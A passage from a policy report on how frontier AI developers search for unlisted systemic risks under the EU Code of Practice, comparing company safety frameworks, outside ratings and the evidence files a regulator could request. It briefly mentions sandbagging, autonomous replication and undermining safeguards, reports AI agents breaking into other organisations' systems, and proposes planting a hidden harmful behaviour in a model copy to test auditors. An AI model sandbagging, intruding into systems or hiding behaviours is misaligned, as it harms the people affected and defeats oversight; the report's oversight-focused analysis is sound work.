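Severity-weighted effort means searching longest where a missed hazard could do the most harm. The developer might spend three weeks on users in crisis and a day on billing errors. This is sensible, and it partly makes up for the fact that the estimates don't account for severity, but it depends on early guesses about severity, which can be poor. In the defence project, the two companies agreed on the severity of only 23 of the 35 hazards they had both found. Two hazards got a rating of "negligible" from one company and "catastrophic"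 from the other, although differences between their designs explained most of the large gaps. Areas that seem harmless should therefore still get a brief search.

### The Code's standards of effort

The Code does not say how long a search for risks should last. It suggests 20 business days, but only for evaluating risks that a signatory has already identified. Measure 2.1 sets no standard of effort, so a signatory has to look for one elsewhere in the Code.

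The glossary of the AI Office's Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best, while the state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception is of little use in an open-ended search, since a developer cannot rule out a risk it hasn't thought of. Signatories' safety frameworks must also be state of the art.

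Signatories probably don't have to calculate a capture–recapture estimate, given how poorly it performs with two teams. But a signatory could hardly describe one team working through one catalogue as the forefront of research. The standard also rises over time, so if methods like that of Li and colleagues prove useful outside coding, a developer that runs thousands of test sessions may need a good reason not to use one.

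The principle of proportionality, which ties the depth of the work to the size of the risk, is hard to apply to unlisted risks because nobody knows the size of a risk before finding it. The sensible solution is to base the depth of the search on what the developer does know, such as the model's abilities, its number of users and how much it differs from earlier models. A minor update to a familiar model would justify a short search, while the first companion chatbot with a realistic voice and a long memory would justify a much longer one. Measure 8.2 also requires that the people responsible have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, so a signatory cannot use a small budget that it set itself to excuse an inadequate search.

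### Combining the rules

For the chatbot, the developer could set a minimum budget in advance and give most of it to the areas where harm could be worst. When one method stopped producing new findings, the team would switch to another. Two groups would work separately for at least part of the time, and the search would continue if their lists of risks barely overlapped. The developer could stop once it had spent the minimum, several different methods had stopped producing new findings and no serious lead was unresolved. Meeting these conditions would be a defensible reason to move on to the next step, but it would not justify claiming that the model has no other serious risks. The developer could give the AI Office the figures along with the assumptions behind them.

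The developer can learn how good its rule was only after release. Caseley and colleagues describe one measure, the share of hazards in accident reports that the original analysis had identified. HAZOP scored 71% on this measure in earlier research. The measure is imperfect because accidents never reveal every hazard, but a developer that recorded it for each model would know roughly how much its past searches had missed. The Code gives signatories a reason to keep this record, because their safety margins must account for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

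## What developers commit to and how outside raters score it

A developer that searches well for risks in one model may not do so for the next. If the practice depends on a few enthusiastic employees, it can end when they leave or when a release is running late, and people outside the company may never find out. A public commitment makes it harder to quietly drop the practice. Developers usually put such commitments in their safety frameworks, which outside raters grade.

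Small differences in wording can change what a developer has committed to in these documents. If a developer writes "we will give an outside team eight weeks with the model", somebody can check whether it did, but a developer that writes "we may consult experts as appropriate" has not committed to consulting anyone.

### Google DeepMind

According to version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers a wide range of risks, using its own risk taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research. It has chosen four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and a combined area covering automated AI research and misaligned models. The company says it continues "to assess whether there are other risk domains" and will update its approach as appropriate.

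This wording is firmer than "may", and the process resembles Measure 2.1 of the Code. But Google DeepMind doesn't say who looks for other risks, how often, for how long or with what access to the models. The words "as appropriate" also let the company decide whether a finding changes anything.

The framework's rule for releasing models is a bigger problem, because Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability thresholds. If staff found that a new voice feature made people emotionally dependent, the finding would not affect the release under this rule until the company added a threshold for dependence. Google's other safety practices, which cover risks outside the framework, might well stop the release, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework how those practices would work. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,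 describes the new version as an improvement that still "relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks. In May 2026 the company added a second document explaining how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

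The five Preparedness Framework criteria described earlier are hard to meet. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same outcome without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. Emotional dependence would probably fail several of the criteria. The rough estimate for the companion chatbot was 1,500 people seriously harmed, people grew attached to chatbots long before 2021, and much of the harm is gradual rather than instantaneous. OpenAI excluded persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria. The company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its monitoring of misuse, and says it also studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

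If OpenAI determines that a capability presents "a real risk of severe harm", it "may decide to monitor it". The word "may" is oddly weak here, since OpenAI has already concluded that the risk is real. OpenAI is firmer in the next paragraph, where it states that it tracks any capability whose risk meets all five criteria.

The framework also has a useful middle option. OpenAI can make a risk that does not yet meet the criteria a "Research Category", which commits it to develop threat models and better measurements. There are five so far:

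- long-range autonomy;
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real conditions;
- autonomous replication;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

This partly answers the objection that a rule requiring measurability shuts out new risks, because the framework still provides for poorly understood ones. But someone has to notice such a risk first, and the framework does not commit OpenAI to a dedicated search. The 2023 beta version was better in this respect because it included a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns". Version 2 has a "holistic risk assessment" but no separate workstream for this.

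OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks and lists the four categories the company currently addresses, which match the Code's four specified risks. It does not mention which other candidates OpenAI considered or why it dropped them. The company "may" ask outside experts for help, but it commits to reassessing the document at least once a year in light of new capabilities, incidents and industry practice, which could lead it to add a category.

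A short public list is weak evidence that OpenAI breaches the Code. The Frontier Governance Framework only summarizes the framework the Code requires, and signatories describe their identification process in Model Reports, which outside raters may never see.

### Anthropic

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria Anthropic used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic (2026) calls the February 2026 version of the policy a comprehensive rewrite, and the company revised it four more times by July.

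Anthropic has made a firm commitment to explain its choice of risks. This is useful because readers can check whether the criteria would exclude a risk that worries them. However, the commitment doesn't require the company to look for more risks. A report could satisfy the policy by clearly explaining why the company chose the same risks as last time.

The reports must cover at least four threats: people with basic technical training making known chemical or biological weapons, well-resourced teams developing new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in important fields. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as those that threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems, so emotional dependence would not qualify.

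Concentration of power gets more attention here than it does among the Code's specified risks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For models above that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls to stop insiders, including a company's own chief executive, from getting around the rules on internal use. It makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Still, this is a good example of a developer considering its own management as a possible source of risk.

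Outside reviewers could point out a missing risk. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly on a report's reasoning and restricts what they publish only to protect confidential information. But its policy requires a review only if a report covers models above the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers also start from a written report and do not necessarily experiment with the model.

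Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Its announcement of the framework lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The announcement does not mention harmful manipulation, which signatories of the Code must assess, or a search for other risks, but it may not describe everything in the framework.

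### Other developers

Meta's July 2025 framework had the clearest process for finding new risks. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), if the expert workshops mentioned earlier turn up a new catastrophic outcome or threat scenario, Meta designs assessments for it. This goes further than Google DeepMind's statement because it specifies how Meta looks for new risks and what it does when it finds one.

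The remaining companies commit to less. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no framework, including Microsoft's, with an explicit aim of discovering new categories of risk.

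Few companies explain which risks they leave out. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is an exception. It excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI, partly because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". It is good that Cohere gave a reason, but research on any new risk is immature, so a company that always applied this rule could never add a new risk.

Developers could easily write better commitments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example safety framework that includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours (METR, 2025). A developer could copy that provision and specify who will do the testing, for how long and with what access.

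### How SaferAI scores a framework

The scores of 7% and 10% mentioned earlier come from an assessment by Stelling and Murray, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They turned the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria and applied these to the frameworks of 12 developers. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

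SaferAI scores each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it partly addresses it. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher proposed scores for three of the dimensions, another proposed scores for governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI then published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement.

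The criteria for unknown risks ask whether a developer has committed to open-ended red-teaming by its own staff and by third parties. A July 2025 table of SaferAI's scores for five companies, published by the Future of Life Institute, includes the weights. Only OpenAI scored above zero:

| What the framework should contain | Share of the item | OpenAI's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adequate method for the internal search, including resources, time and access to the model | 49% | 0% | 0 |
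| Appropriate expertise among the internal searchers | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Appropriate expertise among third parties | 9.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Adequate resources, time and access for third parties | 9.9% | 10% | 1.0 |
| A commitment not to interfere with third parties' findings | 10.2% | 0% | 0 |

The internal search counts for 70% of the item and the third parties for 30%. OpenAI scored 3% on the internal part, because expertise counts for 30% of it and OpenAI got 10% for expertise. It scored 3.3% on the third-party part, where resources, time and access count for a third. The result is:

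0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 3.3% ≈ 3%

The method for the internal search counts for almost half of the item, so a developer could raise its score substantially just by writing down how its staff will search.

### How little the item counts

In the July table, unknown risks made up 20% of the risk identification dimension, which made up 25% of the overall score. A perfect score on unknown risks was therefore worth five points out of 100. OpenAI's 3% contributed about 0.15 of a point.

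A developer could also earn five points for covering the risks in published literature, five for justifying any it excluded, and ten for risk modelling. Meta scored zero for unknown risks but still had the highest score for risk identification, 33%, because it scored 69% for risk modelling.

There is a case for these weights, since some known risks could kill millions of people and experts have good reasons to want detailed models of them. But a weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is misleading here because an excellent model of how somebody might build a biological weapon does not help reveal a risk that nobody has identified. A company that wants to climb the ranking also has more to gain from improving its risk models than from searching for new risks. SaferAI reduces the problem by publishing the score for each item, so readers who care about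 unlisted risks can ignore the total.

The July table gave even less weight to a mechanism for feeding red-team findings into risk models, which was worth about 0.6 of a point. In the later study, all 12 companies scored 10% or less on this too. Their frameworks hardly commit them to working out what harm could follow if testers notice something new and serious.

### Twelve companies

In the study of 12 companies, every framework scored between 0% and 10% for identifying unknown risks. Scores for the whole risk identification dimension were higher because most companies said something about known risks.

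| Developer | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 18% |

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% overall, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion. They conclude that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help on most of the criteria, but the 12 have written very little worth copying on unknown risks.

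If unknown risks still counted for 20% of the risk identification score in this study, a company with the median score of 18% could reach about 23% by getting full marks on them.

### Commitments and practice

The most obvious objection to these scores is that they leave out searches a developer runs without promising to. SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, so other evidence of red-teaming earned no credit. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but did not include it in its framework. They did not want to credit what might have been a discontinued experiment. The thousands of automated audits that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's search through real conversations for unexpected faults, would presumably earn no credit for the same reason.

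SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, included system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for dropping them. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something done only once. Large companies publish more, which would give them an advantage. System cards vary too much in detail to compare fairly, even between models from the same company.

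They accept that a company with good internal practices and a vague framework may score too low, but reply that the criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly. They also argue that any legal liability created by detailed promises is the kind of accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

This is a good defence of the score as a measure of commitment. But readers can easily take 0% to mean that the company does not search, which would be wrong for at least Anthropic and OpenAI.

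A score can also be too high, because a company could earn full marks for promising an open-ended search and then not carry it out. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

The scores also do not measure how well a search would work. A developer could promise ten qualified people, eight weeks and full access to the model, then have everyone start from the same catalogue and find nothing outside it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect this, because they would need internal documents and data on results. Still, a search with no people, time or access will fail, so these criteria are a sensible minimum.

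### Whether the scores are fair

Meta's scores are debatable. SaferAI gave the company 0% for unknown risks in July 2025 and no more than 10% in the later study, despite its expert workshops. This is probably because SaferAI's item is about open-ended red-teaming, and workshop participants may discuss a model without testing it.

But Stelling and colleagues also write that the companies offer no alternative process for finding new risks, which seems too harsh on Meta. Workshops can identify risks that testing would miss, such as the surge in helpline calls. A better item would give credit for any serious method of finding new risks, and more credit for using several.

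SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and second for risk governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in their footnotes and publish their reasoning, so readers can check the scores. G42 scored no better than 10% on unknown risks, so there is no sign of favouritism there. Its overall rank deserves more caution, since people who knew what SaferAI looks for helped to write G42's framework. Campos and Papadatos, who wrote the framework from which SaferAI took its criteria, also co-wrote the assessment. SaferAI is therefore measuring companies against its own proposal, although much of that proposal comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

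Some of the judgements are subjective. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence "barely acknowledges" open-ended testing, which scores 10%, or "partly addresses" it, which scores 25%. Stelling and colleagues also describe their criteria as aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing companies and finding gaps than for deciding whether a company passes.

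The scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company has since published five newer versions. Google DeepMind has updated its framework, and OpenAI has added its Frontier Governance Framework. But the new documents would probably not score much higher on unknown risks. In these documents, none of the three companies commits to spending a set amount of time on an open-ended search, giving the searchers access, or not interfering with their findings. Anthropic might get a little credit for letting its external reviewers publish freely.

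### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July, is a different kind of rating. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in six domains. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

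On safety frameworks, one of the six domains, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F. None of the three had published a framework. Mistral, which signed the Code, also got an F, and the institute recommends that it publish a framework.

Risk identification is one of four indicators in this domain, and the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. There is no separate grade for unlisted risks, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for the index or tell whether a search for new risks affected Anthropic's B-. The advantage of a panel is that its members can use their judgement and consider things no checklist includes.

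The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of company frameworks with the Code is more informative because it has a row on unknown risks. The institute found that Anthropic's policy at the time specified no measures for finding new areas of risk before release, although its red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) could help. It found no specific process at xAI. For OpenAI, it cites red-teaming and bug bounties that look for unknown vulnerabilities in the company's corporate, research and product systems. This seems too generous, because most of that work sounds like ordinary computer security, and finding a flaw in a login page, for example, doesn't identify a new way for a model to harm people.

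Unlike SaferAI, the institute also grades what companies do. Its risk assessment domain covers the tests they have run on their current flagship models, and OpenAI came first, with a C+. The domain has six indicators: tests for dangerous capabilities, how well the company draws out those capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties. The first three all depend on knowing which danger to test for, so a company could do well in this domain without searching for new ones. External testers might notice something unexpected if the company lets them explore.

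The overall grade is an even weaker measure of such searches, because it also covers watermarking of AI output, protection for whistleblowers, and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. These may all be good reasons to trust a company more or less, but they have little to do with how it looks for risks.

The two ratings sometimes order developers differently. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the institute has consistently placed Meta below. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind uses more phrases that leave it discretion. Both rankings can be right because other raters also count research and system cards, which helps Google DeepMind.

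### A rubric for other raters

Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) to help governments, researchers and civil society groups judge frameworks for themselves. The rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Raters grade a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies.

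Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" describe what a framework should be like without specifying what a company must do. This is a serious weakness when the risks are unlisted. Two raters could agree that a robust framework handles unforeseen risks, yet one might give Google DeepMind a B for promising to watch for other risks while the other gave it a D for not explaining how. SaferAI's questions about time, access and expertise make such disagreement less likely.

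Alaga and colleagues suggest applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies and audits. The option of an audit is an advantage, because an auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether testers got the eight weeks they were promised, whether they found anything, and what their managers did about it. Raters who work only from public documents cannot learn any of this, however good their criteria are.

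## What a developer can show a regulator

The AI Office can ask for internal records that outside raters never see. The records a developer needs to keep depend on what it must prove. Under a duty of result, missing a risk is a breach however hard the developer looked. Under a duty of effort, missing a risk is a breach only if the search was poor. A courier usually owes a duty of result to deliver the parcel, while a doctor usually owes a duty of effort because good treatment can fail.

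### Result or effort

A duty of result would treat two developers alike if both missed the same risk, regardless of how thoroughly each had searched. Suppose they release similar companion chatbots, and both miss the surge in helpline calls that follows an update. One had spent two months searching, with outside testers and user interviews, while the other had read one catalogue in an afternoon.

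Some of the Code's wording favours this stricter reading. In Commitment 2, signatories commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model", without qualification. The drafters could have written a softer promise, as they did in Measure 3.5, which requires only "best efforts" to gather information for forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers.

The case for a duty of effort is stronger. Measure 2.1 defines the unlisted risks that signatories must identify as those "obtained through the following process", so a signatory that carries out the process properly has identified what the measure requires. The Code also allows for searches that fail, because signatories must update a Model Report when new developments suggest that their assessment was materially inaccurate. That would be an odd provision if every inaccuracy were already a breach.

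The Code therefore seems to impose a duty of effort for unlisted risks, alongside some stricter requirements. A signatory must include all four specified risks, so it could not excuse leaving out loss of control by saying that it had tried. It must also take account of certain information, such as reports of serious incidents. A developer that found emotional dependence by chance, without any structured process, would still have breached Commitment 2.

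On this reading, an incident that nobody predicted does not prove a breach, but it gives the AI Office a good reason to ask for the search records. But a duty of effort can reward paperwork, especially if a developer would rather not find anything, so the records are of little use unless somebody can check them.

### What to report and what to keep

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe in its Model Report how it looked for risks of the Code's five broad types, the open-ended part of risk identification. The signatory must also explain its assumptions about how people would use the model and describe the access and resources it gave its evaluators.

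The measure covers "any information relevant to understanding" the results, though it does not mention candidate risks that the signatory dropped. A reader can hardly understand why a list contains only the four specified risks without knowing what else the signatory considered, so the AI Office could reasonably expect at least a summary of the dropped candidates.

Signatories normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* requires the interim version to include the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but not a description of how the signatory identified risks. A model could therefore be on the market for three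 weeks before the AI Office learned how its developer had looked for risks.

Updates to the Model Report under Measure 7.6 must include a changelog that explains what changed and why. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, that is a reason to update the report. A developer could usefully add the conditions from its exclusion records, so that a change in how people use the model would prompt a new assessment even if no one remembered the original exclusion.

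Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions, and of why they chose particular methods, so that they can show these to the AI Office on request. They may compile this information when the request arrives rather than keep it all in one place. This saves work, but a file that staff assemble after an incident may give reasons they didn't have at the time. In a recital on incident reporting, signatories recognise that scattered information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they need it.

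The Code also does not make clear how long signatories must keep records of key decisions. It requires them to keep documents such as descriptions of evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, but the later passage on key decisions gives no period. A careful developer would keep both for at least ten years, since some harms take that long to appear.

### Who is responsible for the search

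Under Commitment 8, signatories must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. For the companion chatbot, they might work as follows:

- Oversight: a committee of the board asks what the search covered and whether it had enough time.
- Ownership: the head of product manages the risks that the chatbot creates.
- Support and monitoring: a chief risk officer runs the risk assessments.
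- Assurance: an internal auditor tells the board whether the process is adequate.

A signatory that follows the detailed arrangement in Measure 8.1 is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Under that arrangement, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. The search team should therefore report to the chief risk officer. If it reported to the head of product, someone with a release deadline would decide how long it could search for risks.

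The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist. It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies *effet utile*, a principle of EU law that favours interpretations that give a rule practical effect. A chief risk officer with no staff would be hard to reconcile with that principle, or with the requirement for appropriate resources in Measure 8.2.

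OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides its models in the EU. OpenAI's public framework does not name anyone responsible for finding unlisted risks. A developer could fill this gap with one sentence saying who is responsible, and the AI Office would then know whom to interview.

### A model evidence file

The Code does not prescribe a format for the internal records. The eight items below would let a supervisor follow a search from its plan to its consequences, although a developer could fake any of them or reduce any of them to a formality.

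| Item | What it proves | How it could be hollow | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search plan | The team chose where to look before it knew the results | Somebody wrote it afterwards, or left out awkward areas | The document's edit history, and a comparison with the Code's five types of risk |
| Sources consulted | The team used several kinds of information | Nobody read the long bibliography, or the team interviewed only friendly experts | Picking five sources and asking what each contributed, then calling an interviewee |
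| People and hours | Suitable people spent real time on the search | Staff recorded hours they spent on other work | Calendars, records of access to the model, and separate interviews |
| Candidate list | The search produced something | The team copied a catalogue or split one risk into five | Removing catalogue entries and duplicates to see what is left |
| Exclusion records | The team considered a risk and had a reason to drop it | Every record gives the same stock reason | Asking a specialist to examine a random sample |
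| Dissenting views | Staff could object, and somebody answered them | The file contains only trivial disagreements | An anonymous survey, and interviews with former staff |
| Changes made as a result | The findings affected the product or the release | The developer had already planned the changes | Comparing the dates of the finding, the decision and the change |
| Later review against incidents | The developer checks how good its searches are | The review covers only incidents that the team had predicted | Compiling the list of incidents independently |

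Most of these checks compare the file with something the search team did not write. A team can easily invent a paragraph about thorough testing, but it would also have to alter the access records, calendars and testers' invoices to match.

An exclusion record can be short. For the surge in helpline calls, the team might write that it dropped the risk on 3 March because only 2,000 people used companion apps built on the model, and that it would reconsider at 50,000. It might add that one psychologist disagreed because a single app could reach 50,000 users in a month. A supervisor can test each part of this record, but could not test the phrase "low likelihood" on its own.

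Random sampling is better at finding recurring problems than isolated mistakes. Suppose the file contains 60 exclusion records and the supervisor examines ten at random. If 12 of the 60 lack proper reasoning, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If only three do, the chance falls to about 43%. The supervisor should therefore also choose a few records deliberately, starting with the risks that would do the most harm if the team was wrong to exclude them.

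Recorded dissent is probably the most revealing item in the file. Thoughtful people usually disagree about some of the risks of a new kind of product, so a file without any disagreement deserves a closer look, although a small team may have agreed. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include staff who can challenge decisions and anonymous surveys in which they feel comfortable raising concerns. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which an employee can use to report an objection that is missing from the file.

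Changes to the product are the best evidence that managers took the search seriously, because changes cost money. If the developer began to release personality updates to a few users at a time after the team raised the helpline problem, somebody clearly thought the finding mattered. A supervisor shouldn't demand changes after every search, because a good search can find nothing serious.

### Testing the search itself

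Even an honest record of risk identification work mostly shows that people worked hard. To test whether the team can find hazards, the developer can plant one and see whether the team notices it. AuditBench tested AI auditors in this way.

For the chatbot, the internal auditor could have engineers outside the search team train a copy that behaves normally for about 40 exchanges and then starts talking the user out of plans to see friends. The team would receive this copy as if it were the version for release. Testers who held only short conversations would miss the problem. The team should know that such tests happen, but not when, and the developer must make sure that the altered copy never reaches the public.

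A second test checks what happens to a warning after it arrives. The auditor could send a realistic complaint about an unlisted harm through the ordinary feedback form, then record whether it reached the search team and whether anyone added the harm to the candidates. This would catch a different weakness from the first test. OpenAI had a monitoring alert weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it had more trouble working out what the signal implied than noticing it.

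Passing such a test a few times proves little. A team that finds only 55% of hazards of this kind would find all five planted hazards about 5% of the time. The developer could also choose easy hazards or tip off the team, so an external evaluator should choose some of the hazards. Failure is more informative, because a team that misses four out of five clearly needs better methods.

The deeper problem is that somebody has to think of a hazard before planting it. The auditor can reduce this problem by using the company's unpublished near misses instead of the catalogues, but the test still measures how well a team finds hazards that someone else already knows about.

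Comparing past searches with later events avoids this limitation, because nobody chooses what goes wrong. A year after release, the developer could collect every serious incident, near miss and well-supported complaint, and sort them into four groups:

- risks that the team had identified and assessed;
- risks that it had considered and dropped;
- risks that it had missed but could reasonably have foreseen;
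- risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

The second group tests the exclusion records, and the third tests the search. The developer will be tempted to put every embarrassing case in the fourth, so someone independent should sort the cases, using only the information available at the time. Much of the material should already exist, because signatories must include a root cause analysis in their serious incident reports and investigate these incidents to improve risk assessment.

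The developer could get an answer sooner by giving a new team the documents from before a known incident and asking what might go wrong. But people may remember the incident, and an AI model may have been trained on accounts of it, so a little-known near miss from another part of the company would be a fairer test.

### The file as an argument

Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power often present evidence as an assurance argument, in which a claim rests on several steps and each step rests on evidence. Here the claim would be that the developer searched properly for systemic risks from the chatbot and acted on what it found:

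1. The team looked in the right places. The search plan covers the Code's five types of risk and the model's expected uses, including companion apps.
2. Capable people did the work. The list of sources, the hours and the access records support this.
3. Their methods could find a hazard that was not on any list. The evidence is the planted hazards, the reviews of past searches and the candidates that came from outside the catalogues. This is the weakest step.
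4. The team dropped candidates only for good reasons. The exclusion records and dissenting views support this.
5. The findings influenced the developer's decisions. The evidence is the changes to the product or its release.

Four of the five steps are about what people did, which ordinary records can show. The third step is the weakest because it draws a conclusion about unknown hazards from success with known ones. A team might find every behaviour the auditor planted in a model and still never think about helplines, because a model's behaviour and the capacity of an emergency service are different subjects. Estimates of how many hazards remain unfound can add a little support, but they have weaknesses too.

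The developer should mark this step as weak in the file and explain how it has compensated, for example by using a larger safety margin, releasing the chatbot gradually or monitoring it more closely in the first months. A supervisor should be suspicious of an argument in which all five steps look equally secure.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The requests for information of 24 August 2026 included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the subjects included protecting models from theft, giving external evaluators access, using outside safety advice, and monitoring models after release. The answers could show something about how developers look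 for risks, but none of these subjects is risk identification itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A developer therefore cannot count on choosing which records the regulator sees.

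A formal request also makes it riskier for a developer to rely on documents with little real work behind them. The Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, as well as for breaking the underlying rules, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The company can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission may then make them binding. A developer that searched poorly for risks might, for example, commit to eight weeks of outside testing before its next release.

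In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about risk assessment comes closest to the duty to search. A good answer would identify the entry missing from the old candidate list and show the new list, rather than promise to take safety more seriously.

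The reach of these powers is uncertain. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to testing because of its research exemption, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes similar doubts among legal experts. This matters because developers do much of their open-ended testing before release. The exemption could make it difficult to penalise a developer for an accident during a test. A regulator should have less difficulty asking how the developer identified risks in a model it has since released, because signatories must describe that process in the Model Report.

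### Relying on what developers declare

In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

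The criticism is fair, and it applies especially to open-ended identification. The AI Office can rerun a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and compare the scores, but it cannot repeat a search for risks in the same way because a second team would have different ideas.

The EU can test some models itself rather than rely only on what companies tell it. Cornelißen reports that by September 2026 its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. But staff are scarce. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They also recommended a separate foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and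 consider what it meant for the Office.

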